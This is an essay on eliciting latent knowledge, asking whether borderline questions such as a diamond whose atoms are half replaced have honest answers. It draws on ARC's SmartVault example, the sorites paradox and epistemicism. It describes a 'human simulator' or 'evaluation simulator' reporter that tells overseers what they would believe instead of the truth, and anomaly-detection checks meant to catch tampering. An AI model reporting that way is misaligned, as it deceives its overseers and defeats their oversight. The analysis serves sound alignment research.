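# Whether questions with no fact of the matter can be objects of latent-knowledge elicitation

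## Latent knowledge, vague questions and the example of the diamond

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot observe. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. ARC works on making AI systems do what people intend. The knowledge is "latent" because it is in the system's internal state and need not appear in its outputs. The usual examples are questions that have an answer, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. But even someone who knows every physical fact about a case may be unable to settle whether a word such as "alive", "bald" or "same" applies to it. It is then unclear what an honest system should report, or whether it has any knowledge to elicit.

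### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to run, so an AI runs it. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge from the forecast footage whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose forecasts that model scores highly.

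People judge the plans by the footage. The footage looks just as good when a plan lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, as when it stops the thief, so nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, and they would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

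Yet the predictor has the missing fact in some sense, because it could hardly forecast what a doctored camera will show unless the doctoring had left some trace in its computation. The proposal is to extract that fact with a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply trustworthy answers only for scenes they understand. A first attempt is therefore to have a weak AI operate the vault in ways people can follow, where any tampering is obvious, and to train the reporter on people's answers about those scenes. With luck, it will also answer truthfully about scenes people cannot follow.

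To show how this can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may instead have only a variable for each point in space, which records what is there. A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers from what the predictor represents about the world. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that location. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions, works out what a human would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

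People understood every scene in the training data, so what a human would conclude from the footage is also what happened. The translator and the simulator therefore give the same answers and get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the people labeling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the translator is penalized for correct answers. The difference becomes clear only when a stronger AI finds a plan that people cannot see through, and the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

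Better data only partly solves the problem. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and afterwards supplies the correct answers. If the operator exploited a software flaw that the watchers never thought of, a reporter that copies the watchers now gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a tireless watcher, who checks every flaw a human could think of, fits the new data and still fails when the vault exploits physics that no human knows.

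*ARC's first technical report*, ARC's announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This assumes that the human's model contains something for the AI's model to map to. It generally does when the question is where a diamond is, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep to such questions, which they call the "narrow" version of the problem.

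### Why a question may get no plain yes or no

Sometimes a person can't answer a question because they lack information. "Did anyone open the vault last night?" has an answer, and a person who doesn't know it needs a log or a witness.

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. If a forty-year-old woman is standing in the vault with her mother, the answer to "Is there a child in there?" is yes on the first meaning and no on the second. Asking the speaker which meaning they intended resolves the ambiguity.

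A question can also fail because a name or description in it refers to nothing, which philosophers call reference failure. The standard example is "The king of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell read the sentence as claiming, among other things, that there is exactly one king of France, which makes it false. Peter Strawson replied in 1950, as *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* recounts, that the sentence presupposes that there is a king, and that without one a speaker cannot use it to say anything true or false. "Is our diamond still in the vault?" would fail in this way if the box placed in the vault had been empty all along. It would be more helpful to reply that there never was a diamond than to answer yes or no.

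A vague concept has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres tall may be a borderline case of "tall", and no measurement, however precise, would settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, though, that many apparent borderline cases are borderline only relative to a method. A boy may look neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese, for example, but his body mass index may settle the question. A case is borderline in the absolute sense only if no possible inquiry could settle it, and people can be too quick to conclude that none could. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

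Hesitation alone is weak evidence of vagueness. In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues describe six situations that produce a middle group between the clear cases and the clear non-cases. In one, the property comes in degrees. In others, the person classifying does not know where the boundary lies, several people draw it differently, or the facts about some of the objects are uncertain.

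Reference works disagree about how far vagueness differs from ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity whose readings lie very close together. For example, "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are both ways of making "tall" precise, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two because a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by choosing a meaning but cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. This second observation is the useful one for someone questioning a machine, because it shows when asking for clarification can help. A reporter faced with an ambiguous question can ask which meaning the person wants. If it asks the same thing about a borderline case, the person has no ready answer and can only invent a new rule, which slightly changes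 the question.

The most important distinction here is between vagueness and ignorance, because "it's borderline" and "I don't know" sound so alike. In *Borderline vs. unknown*, Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014) use an example in which men from 1.80 metres up are clearly tall and men between 1.70 and 1.80 metres are borderline. If you learn that Paul is borderline tall, you can place his height within ten centimetres. If you learn only that his height is unknown, you have learned about other people's records but nothing about Paul. Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, draw the same contrast with a woman called Ethel and the word "short". Ciucci and colleagues compare Paul with George, who is either single or not, though nobody has found out which. They count "borderline" as complete knowledge of whether Paul is tall, a question without a yes-or-no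 answer, whereas people have incomplete knowledge of whether George is single, which does have one.

Ignorance and the absence of a fact of the matter are easy to confuse, partly because the same notation serves for both. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, a statement has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the value of "A or B" is the larger of the two values. Suppose ½ means "unknown" and we don't know whether George is single. Then each half of "George is single or George is not single" has the value ½, so the whole sentence does too. But we know the sentence is true whatever George's circumstances, so the rules fail as a logic of ignorance. If Paul is a borderline case and ½ means "no fact of the matter", "Paul is tall or Paul is not tall" also has the value ½, but philosophers disagree about whether that result is wrong. If a reporter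 outputs only "0.5", its listener can't tell which meaning applies.

A question is *indeterminate* when nothing settles which answer is correct. Theories of vagueness disagree about whether borderline questions are indeterminate. On one theory, a sharp boundary exists but people cannot know where it is. Either way, the point about Paul holds: learning that a case is borderline gives someone information about it.

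### The paradox of the heap

Vagueness also has a paradox of its own, the sorites (from the Greek for "heap"), usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. It takes three lines:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. If you take one grain from a heap, what remains is a heap.
3. One grain of sand does not make a heap.

Each line looks true, but they cannot all be true. If we apply the second line 9,999 times to the heap in the first, we conclude that a single grain is a heap. The second line is the natural one to reject, but rejecting it means accepting that, for some exact number of grains, a heap stops being a heap when one grain is removed. Nobody can say what that number is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most accounts that trace vagueness to the meanings of words hold that there is no fact of the matter about which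 case is the last to qualify.

The argument can be made about things other than sand. According to the same entry, it needs a word and a series of cases ordered along whatever dimension determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must hardly differ, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

### A diamond replaced atom by atom

Christiano and colleagues give such a series in a footnote. They write that a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one is a central example of undetectable robbery, while someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years is a non-central example. Plutarch describes a similar case in the passage that opens *The Ship of Theseus*. The Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing decayed planks with new timber, and philosophers came to disagree about whether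 it was still the same ship.

Suppose this slow replacement is under way in the SmartVault, and an overseer asks, "Is this the diamond we put in the vault?" Suppose also that the answers are as follows.

| Share of atoms replaced | Is it the diamond we put in? |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | Clearly yes |
| Between 30% and 70% | Borderline |
| 70% or more | Clearly no |

The figures 30 and 70 are stipulations. Nothing in English picks them out, and the edges of a real borderline region would themselves be blurred. Ciucci and colleagues likewise treat the exact edges in their height example as artefacts of the model. Some people will also object that a thing survives any amount of gradual replacement, as one party held about the ship. They can substitute any example with a clear yes at one end, a clear no at the other and a stretch in between where neither is clear.

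Suppose exactly half the atoms are new and the predictor has tracked every one of them. The question is then hard to answer because it is vague, since the other explanations can be ruled out. No relevant physical fact is missing, so the difficulty isn't ignorance. Nor is the question ambiguous, provided everyone understands "the diamond we put in" to mean that very stone and not one just like it. The description also refers to something, because a diamond did go in.

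The camera has shown the same sparkling stone since the first day. A human simulator therefore answers "yes" at every stage, including the last, when none of the original atoms is left and the answer is plainly wrong. A direct translator correctly answers "yes" early on and "no" at the end. At the halfway point, it can read off the share of replaced atoms with perfect accuracy, but it must answer in the human's terms, and the human concept of "the same diamond" doesn't determine whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

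This makes the case awkward for latent-knowledge elicitation, which aims to recover what a system believes. Ordinarily, some fact about the world makes a belief true or false. The predictor correctly believes that half the atoms are new, but if it also has a belief about whether this is the same diamond, there may be no fact that makes that belief true or false.

The choice of answer still has practical consequences. "Yes" would be *false determinacy*, a definite answer to a question that has no determinate one. An overseer who trusted it would conclude that at most 30% of the atoms had gone. "I don't know" would lead the overseer to look for evidence that could not help. From "indeterminate", the overseer could infer that between 30% and 70% of the atoms had gone, much as "borderline tall" gives Paul's height to within ten centimetres. But the training set described above contains only questions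 that people could answer confidently, so it gives a reporter no examples where "indeterminate" is the correct answer.

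## How the elicitation problem treats questions without a clear answer

Christiano and colleagues' definition, read literally, allows a reporter to answer either "yes" or "no" about the half-replaced diamond. They ask for a training method that produces a model meeting three conditions. The model must run about as fast as the original, do the original job about as well, and, when asked a question, not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

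### What it takes to fail

An answer can meet the condition without being true. If the predictor does not know that the diamond is gone, the reporter is allowed to say that it is still there. To show that a reporter has failed, a critic has to name a better answer and argue that the model knew it was better.

A reporter might answer "yes" when asked whether a diamond with half its atoms replaced is the one we put in. The critic might propose "no", but the predictor, which has tracked every atom, has no information that favours "no" over "yes". The same is true if the reporter answers "no" and the critic proposes "yes". As long as the critic has only those two answers to compare, a reporter could answer every borderline question at random and still satisfy the condition.

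A stronger rival is "It's borderline, because half the atoms are new". The model answers in ordinary language, so it could have said this. Whether it *knows* that this beats "yes" depends on what knowledge is, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition. They list seven signs which together strongly suggest that a model knew better:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, both in the case at hand and in all the relevant training examples.
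- The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and any ambiguity in its definition.
- The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and it answers correctly where people can work out the answer themselves.
- The thing matters to the model's original task, so that different facts would call for different outputs.
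- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and the model does better at its task because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature earns the model a much better score than it would get if the worse answer were the right one.

An ordinary theft can meet all of these conditions. The half-replaced diamond does not meet the first, because the question about it is borderline. It also lacks the required gap between the answers, because the ambiguity in "same diamond" covers the whole distance from "yes" to "no". The comparison of scores starts from a world in which the better answer is right, but here "no" is not clearly right either.

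"Borderline" is a better rival answer because it may well be right, but the question is still ambiguous. The case therefore lacks the full set of seven signs that Christiano and colleagues would find compelling as evidence against a training method. This doesn't prove that the model is ignorant, since they say a model could know something without showing all seven. Until someone solves the problem, they leave the final verdict on what a model knew to human judgement.

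### Narrow elicitation and four border cases

*Narrow elicitation* covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It leaves out questions that depend on how a word is defined, and it does not require the model to explain new concepts. If important things happen that people have no way to ask about, Christiano and colleagues would let the model attribute them to chance.

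Whether a question is narrow depends on what an informed person would say, so "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" is narrow even when nobody watching could tell. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Christiano adds that ambiguity applies to particular properties of the world in a given state, rather than to whole states. If half the atoms of the diamond in the vault have been replaced, "How many atoms are new?" is narrow but "Is this the diamond we put in?" is not. If only a tenth are new, both questions are narrow. An overseer who can't see the atoms therefore can't tell whether the question they are asking is narrow. The predictor is better placed to tell, but the success condition doesn't require the reporter to report whether the question is narrow.

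Christiano and colleagues think research should mostly ignore borderline cases, since a method that fails on a clear case has failed however it handles borderline ones. They still discuss four to show what they mean, but only two are mainly about vagueness.

In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. People expect no explanation for such a choice beyond randomness, so a model that answers "randomness" passes without reporting anything odd about Bob. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. People would explain that answer by saying that he learned it and is reporting it honestly, so a model that answers that Bob learned it in school is unambiguously wrong. The difficulty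 here is that people lack concepts for what is going on inside Bob, and it can arise even when no word in the question is vague.

The ship of Theseus case is closer to the diamond case. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and an overseer who asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. Normally the AI should say "yes", even though its own description contains no lasting chairs. If someone secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for an identical-looking one, calling it the same chair without further explanation would be unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues hold that this is also true if someone replaced the whole chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. They allow that "same" is more ambiguous there, but the AI still must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

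For the half-replaced diamond, this rules out a bare "yes" and requires the reporter to add that someone has been replacing the atoms. The formal success condition is looser, forbidding the bare "yes" only if the model unambiguously knows that the fuller answer is better. The seven signs don't establish that for a question this ambiguous, so a reporter could meet the condition without mentioning the replacement.

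In the miasma example, the overseers falsely believe that miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, causes flu, while the AI knows that viruses do. If ten people fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill instead, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was not to blame. They don't require these answers, though. They would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, and they call the question of what the AI ought to say philosophical. Read strictly, "miasma was present" is false in both cases, much as Russell thought "The king of France is bald" was false.

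The last case is a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch and put on a plate. Christiano and colleagues don't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because it isn't clear which patterns of atoms count as one. They do expect clear answers about where it came from. Someone who wants a strawberry from a plant can ask whether this one grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and which plant the seed came from. If the strawberry has an ordinary origin, the answers lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. If the AI assembled the fruit, they don't, and the model should at least report that something happened that the person would not understand.

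### Asking why it looks that way

Christiano and colleagues replace "Is it really an X?" with "Why does it look like an X?" when the first question has no clear answer. They expect the second question to catch the deceptions that matter, because something that lacks the normal cause looks normal only if someone has worked to make it look that way. For example, a video screen in front of the camera could show almost anything, so it would show people going about their business only if someone had made sure of it.

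This works well on the half-replaced diamond. Whether it is the same stone may have no answer, but we can still explain why it looks the same as it did last year. Someone has been replacing its carbon atoms with similar ones. The predictor can represent that, and a reporter's answer is wrong if it contradicts this.

ARC's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, turns the idea into a procedure. Researchers would first find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in training cases without tampering. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Researchers would then test whether the same explanation holds in each new case. It fails if a thief replaces the diamond with a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces on them damp out small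 disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. ARC suggests defining "not stealing the diamond" as any action after which the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. If that definition worked, finding out why the diamond appears on camera would also settle whether the word "stolen" applies.

But the causal question can be vague too. Suppose someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time, and after each replacement we ask whether the stone still looks the same for the normal reason. After the first replacement, the normal explanation is nearly complete, and after the last it doesn't apply at all. In between, it applies to some atoms and not others, and it's hard to see what share would have to be replaced before the reason stopped being normal. This is the same sorites problem that arises for "the same diamond". We could insist that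 a single deliberate replacement makes the reason abnormal, which gives a sharp answer but also implies that a chair with one new screw looks the same for an abnormal reason.

ARC's more detailed version of the test uses degrees, which suits such cases better. Suppose a diamond can look undisturbed for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Researchers don't know which reasons are bad, such as tampering, but they have prepared the training data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones make up less than some small share ε of the total probability. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total might then be the full set of good ones. For a new case, the algorithm looks for the set, among these, that explains the least of what the camera shows. If that set doesn't explain enough of the picture, the case counts as suspect. Someone still has to decide how much is enough,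 and they would base that decision on caution, since the meaning of "normal" doesn't determine it.

The word "normal" also causes trouble in cases where nothing is gradual. ARC gives the example of training data in which nobody ever tries to steal the diamond. If the AI later stops a real thief by some clever means, the diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training, and the test may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI's own swarm shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. The critic doubts that anyone can define "normal" so that it includes the reason the diamond stayed in the vault here but excludes camera tampering. The critic expects false alarms whenever a robber turns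 up with a slightly different drill, while colleagues at ARC expected them only for stranger events. Because no working algorithm exists, the critic isn't sure that this disagreement has definite content.

A possible remedy from ARC uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond, both sensors give good readings because of the same earlier fact, that the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with each sensor, the readings lack that shared cause. The test would therefore look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. This handles a clever defence, but it seems to handle replicas less well, since a replica of the right weight would itself be the shared cause of both readings. So would the half-replaced stone, and the test would not show whether it is the original stone.

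All this depends on when two causal routes count as different. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, researchers were still trying to define "distinct mechanisms" formally. The causal question has a clear answer more often than the question about identity does, which helps in the case of the slowly replaced diamond, but it doesn't always have one.

### Questions as variables

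Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows showing which variables affect which, and with nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Someone may ask it about sunshine, which nobody measured.

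In this framework a question is the name of a variable, and an answer reports a value for that variable. An answer is truthful if the variable really has that value. It is honest if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every possible value ŷ, with the probabilities taken from the agent's model of the world.

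Let Y be "this is the diamond we put in", with the values "yes" and "no". The diagram gives Y one of these values in every situation, so it treats the question as having an answer even when the diamond is half-replaced. The agent has to divide its probability between the two values. If it divides it equally, both answers are honest, which matches the result of Christiano and colleagues' success condition. At 51% to 49%, only "yes" is honest, but it isn't clear what the extra 2% would be evidence of. In the sunshine example, probabilities stand in for a missing measurement, but in the vault example the predictor already has every measurement.

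One repair is to leave "the same diamond" out of the diagram and keep "share of atoms replaced", which always has a value. This fits Friedl and colleagues' assumption that every question refers unambiguously to a variable that developers and agent share. But the variable would have to be left out in every case, not only when the share is between 30% and 70%, so the reporter could no longer answer "no" even when all the atoms are new. Overseers would have to ask about atoms instead, and they may not know how to phrase their questions when the underlying facts are stranger than atoms.

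The other repair is to add a third value, "borderline". The share of atoms replaced then determines the answer, given the boundaries stipulated for the diamond. At 50%, "borderline" has probability 1, so it is the only honest answer, and an agent that says "yes" knows that its answer is false. However, the variable switches abruptly from "yes" to "borderline" just above 30%, whereas real borderline regions have blurred edges. Adding more values for cases on the edge would only create more edges. Adding a third value also assumes a position in a philosophical dispute. If "same diamond" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, two values were enough, and "borderline" means only that we don't know which one applies.

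The added value seems the better of the two choices for someone who believes that borderline questions are indeterminate. It keeps the clear cases and confines the arbitrariness to narrow ranges at the edges.

Friedl and colleagues mention other ways to interpret a question, but a repair is still needed. The agent could take the question as asking whether it believes any value is the right one. It could then answer no, but it could say the same about a coin that has landed out of sight. Or it could take the question as asking for its credences, or degrees of belief. With a credence of 0.5, as with Kleene's ½, the listener can't tell whether the answer is unknown or doesn't exist.

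The impossibility in the title comes instead from how the agent is graded and trained. Suppose that an evaluator grades the agent's answers by its own best guess, and that it never errs during training but would err in some situation outside training. Suppose too that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally on the training data. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. They call this agent an evaluation simulator. It is a version of the human simulator in which the grader can be of any kind, not only a human.

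The proof generalises the SmartVault problem. It compares a reward for giving the most probable answer with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same behaviour maximises both rewards, so an indifferent method provides no basis for rejecting an agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator.

The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely one is. It also leaves open methods that are not indifferent, such as those that examine the model's internals as well as its answers. A companion theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. This matters for the repair with three values, under which a grader who confidently marks "yes" as correct for a half-replaced diamond is making such a mistake.

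Both results hold even for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the sun was shining. A method that overcame them would therefore still need a rule for borderline questions, such as the one about the diamond.

### Excluded or postponed

Friedl and colleagues present their restrictions as limitations. They assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, and they suggest that later work might relax this assumption. They also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world, but they leave the question open and don't argue that it has no answer.

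Most of what Christiano and colleagues write about border cases is likewise advice on where to start. They recommend beginning with narrow questions whether or not the wider problem needs solving later, and they think most readers should focus on this reason for starting there. They acknowledge that earlier research on matching an AI's concepts to human ones often focused on edge cases, and say they are deliberately setting part of that work aside. In a footnote they admit that they can't say precisely what a correct translation between the two sets of concepts should do, or even why one should exist. If someone solved the clear cases, Christiano and colleagues would consider building examples where it isn't clear what the reporter should say.

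On this evidence, ambiguous questions are excluded for methodological reasons, and neither work argues that a model has nothing to report about a borderline case. But "unambiguously" appears in the success condition as well as in the advice to researchers, so a training method could count as a complete solution and still produce a reporter that picks "yes" or "no" at random whenever the true state of the vault makes the question borderline. Christiano and colleagues ask for more than the condition requires in their remarks on the replaced chair. They also argue, separately, that safety doesn't depend on the ambiguous cases, which would make the omission harmless if they are right.

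## Epistemicism, on which every vague question has an unknowable answer

Christiano and colleagues set borderline questions aside without deciding whether they have answers. Epistemicists hold that every borderline question has one. They think a vague word has a sharp boundary, and a borderline case lies too close to it for anyone to know which side the case is on. Timothy Williamson defended the view in "Vagueness and Ignorance" (1992) and in the book *Vagueness* (1994), and Roy Sorensen is its other main defender. If someone replaced the atoms of the diamond in the vault one by one, epistemicists think a single replacement would make it no longer the diamond we put in.

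Most people find this incredible when they first hear it. Williamson's case for it starts from logic.

### From true or false to a single atom

Williamson argues for bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Domosławski (2022), in a doctoral thesis that defends epistemicism, sets out the argument from three assumptions:

- If someone says that something is so, what they say is true exactly when it is so.
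- If someone says that something is so, what they say is false exactly when it is not so.
- Either it is so or it is not so. (Logicians call this the law of excluded middle.)

Suppose half the atoms are new and someone says, "This is the diamond we put in." By the third assumption, either it is that diamond or it isn't. If it is, the statement is true by the first assumption. If it isn't, the statement is false by the second. So the statement is true or false, even though the case is borderline.

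If we number the stages by how many atoms are new, the statement is true at stage 0, false at the final stage, and either true or false at every stage between. Any nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so there is a first stage at which the statement is false. The boundary lies between that stage and the one before it, where the statement is true. The same reasoning resolves the paradox of the heap, because the premise that removing one grain never matters is false.

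Someone who believes that borderline statements are neither true nor false has to reject one of the assumptions or read it more weakly. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, suggests a weaker reading. Whenever "This is our diamond" is true, so is "It is true that this is our diamond". But when the first sentence is neither true nor false, the second is false, so the two don't always match in truth value, and the argument against truth-value gaps fails. Wright isn't sure whether this position is stable, but sees no clear reason why it shouldn't be.

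Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, points out that the conclusion about ignorance doesn't depend on truth. Either this is our diamond or it isn't. We don't know that it is, and we don't know that it isn't, so there seems to be something we don't know. Anyone who gives up bivalence but keeps excluded middle still has to deal with this argument.

That leaves excluded middle, which fails for borderline cases in Kleene's three-valued logic. Williamson defends it by weighing the advantages and drawbacks of keeping it against those of giving it up. His *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) lists the advantages of keeping classical logic and the ordinary principles about truth: simplicity, clarity, power, past success and a good fit with well-confirmed theories elsewhere. These are reasons to prefer a theory that leaves logic alone, other things being equal, but their strength depends on how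 serious the theory's drawbacks are.

Sorensen offers another argument for a sharp boundary. His example is two clones who grow tall at the same rate, but the argument also applies to diamonds. If we replace the atoms of two identical stones at the same speed, starting on stone A one second before stone B, it seems that A must stop being the original stone before B does. If so, there is a moment when A has stopped and B hasn't, although they differ by only one second's work. We can make the head start as short as we like, so the boundary must be perfectly sharp.

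Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. "Someone has replaced an atom" is precise, but "it is no longer the same diamond" is not, unless we already accept what Sorensen is trying to prove. This reply seems to me to work only for people who have another account of vagueness. Wright acknowledges that it depends on making sense of "definitely" without treating it as another word for "knowably".

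### Why nobody could find the boundary

If the boundary exists, an epistemicist has to explain why we can't find it. Williamson starts from ordinary inexact knowledge. Someone who judges a distant tree by eye can know that it is taller than 2 metres and shorter than 200, but not that it is exactly 15. If the tree had been slightly taller, they would still have judged it to be exactly 15 metres and been wrong. Knowledge requires safety from error, which Williamson describes in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* as the condition that a person knows something only if they are not relevantly close to a possible mistake.

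In the diamond case, suppose an observer can't tell *n* replacements from *n* + 1. The observer can know that the diamond is the same after *n* replacements only if it is still the same after *n* + 1, because otherwise they would be too close to a mistake. If N is the last stage at which the diamond is the same, the observer can't know that it is the same at N, because it isn't at N + 1. They therefore can't know that N is the last such stage either. If the observer's margin for error is a thousand atoms, they can't know that the diamond is the same at any of the last thousand stages before the boundary.

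But the predictor has an exact count of the atoms and always distinguishes one stage from the next. Dorr raises a related problem. If 100 grains can make a heap, they can do so in every possible situation. The belief that they can is then true in every nearby situation, so the simple margin principle can't explain why we don't know it.

Williamson answers that the words could easily have meant something different. "The same diamond" gets its meaning from how people use it, and they could easily have used it a little more strictly. The boundary would then have been slightly lower, nobody would have noticed, and the same words about the same stone would have been false. Domosławski compares this with measuring a tree using a yardstick from a careless workshop. The tree may be exactly ten sticks high, but you don't know that it is ten yards high, because you could easily have been given a longer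 stick. Similarly, the predictor counts the atoms perfectly but hasn't checked exactly what "the same diamond" means.

Suppose the boundary is at 52% replaced, but could easily have been anywhere from 30% to 70% if usage had been different. At 20%, "It's the same diamond" is true and would have been true on any of those usages, so someone can know it. At 50%, the sentence is still true, but it would have been false if the boundary had been at 45%, so nobody knows it. At 60%, the sentence is false, and nobody knows that either.

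This explanation works only if small changes in usage move the boundary. Critics suggest that a boundary might stay where it is until usage changes a lot. Williamson replies that the places where it stayed would then be natural boundaries of a sort, and that 52% of a diamond does not look like one. He thinks it more plausible that small changes move the boundary, but does not claim that this is beyond doubt.

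### What a reporter would be reporting

On this view, "Is this the diamond we put in?" always has a right answer, but the predictor may contain no knowledge of it. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate. The predictor could track every atom in the vault without learning the answer, because the missing fact is about English.

Epistemicism can explain why a predictor that has counted every atom in a stone would still assign a probability between 0 and 1 to its being the same stone. If the predictor is 51% confident that a half-replaced diamond is the same one, an epistemicist can say that its slight lean towards "yes" reflects evidence about where the boundary lies.

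Suppose the predictor's evidence puts the boundary somewhere between 30% and 70% and favours no part of that range. At *x*% replaced, the diamond is still the same if the boundary is above *x*, so within the range

credence that it is the same = (70 − *x*) / 40.

At 40% replaced, the credence is 30/40, or 0.75. At 50% it is 0.5, and at 60% it is 0.25. These figures assume an even spread, and a system that knew more about usage might have reason to spread its credence differently.

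A reporter that gives these numbers is expressing ignorance. If it answers with a flat "yes" at 50%, it is guessing, and if the boundary is at 52%, the guess is true. Its fault is overconfidence rather than false determinacy, because the question does have a determinate answer. Williamson also holds that people should assert only what they know, and by that standard the reporter shouldn't say "yes" even when "yes" is correct.

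The credence alone can mislead an overseer, because it mixes uncertainty about the boundary with uncertainty about the stone. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, discusses a coloured patch hidden in a bag. There is a 0.5 chance that the patch is clearly red and a 0.5 chance that it is a borderline shade. Someone who gives the borderline shade an even chance of being red should then be 0.75 confident that the patch is red. Similarly, a predictor that thinks it equally likely that 20% or 50% of the atoms are new should have a credence of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 that the diamond is the same. It would have the same credence if it knew that exactly 40% were new. Counting the atoms would help only if the predictor didn't already know how many were new. A useful reporter would therefore give its credences about the atoms as well as the 0.75.

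### Whether more data on usage would help

According to Domosławski, Williamson explains our ignorance of a vague word's boundary by two gaps in our knowledge. We don't have all the facts about how people use the word, and we don't know how those facts determine what it means. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, which might help with the first gap. But Williamson doubts that we will ever learn enough about how use fixes meaning to locate the boundaries of our words.

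If a system closes the first gap and knows what every English speaker would say at every stage of the replacement, the safety argument is much weaker. That argument relied on people keeping the same belief while the meaning of their words shifted unnoticed, but this system would notice such a shift. If speakers had been a little stricter, it would have had different data and could have given a different answer.

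It would still need a rule for getting from use to meaning. Suppose the share of speakers who call the stone the same falls steadily, from all of them when 30% of its atoms have been replaced to none when 70% have. One rule puts the boundary where speakers are evenly split, which is at 50%. Another says a word applies only where at least two thirds of speakers would apply it, which puts the boundary at about 43%. The two rules give different answers for a stone with 45% of its atoms replaced. Another survey can't settle which rule is right, because both rules start from the same survey results. The clear cases can't settle it either, because both rules give the same answers there. A reporter trained on answers that people give confidently would have the same problem.

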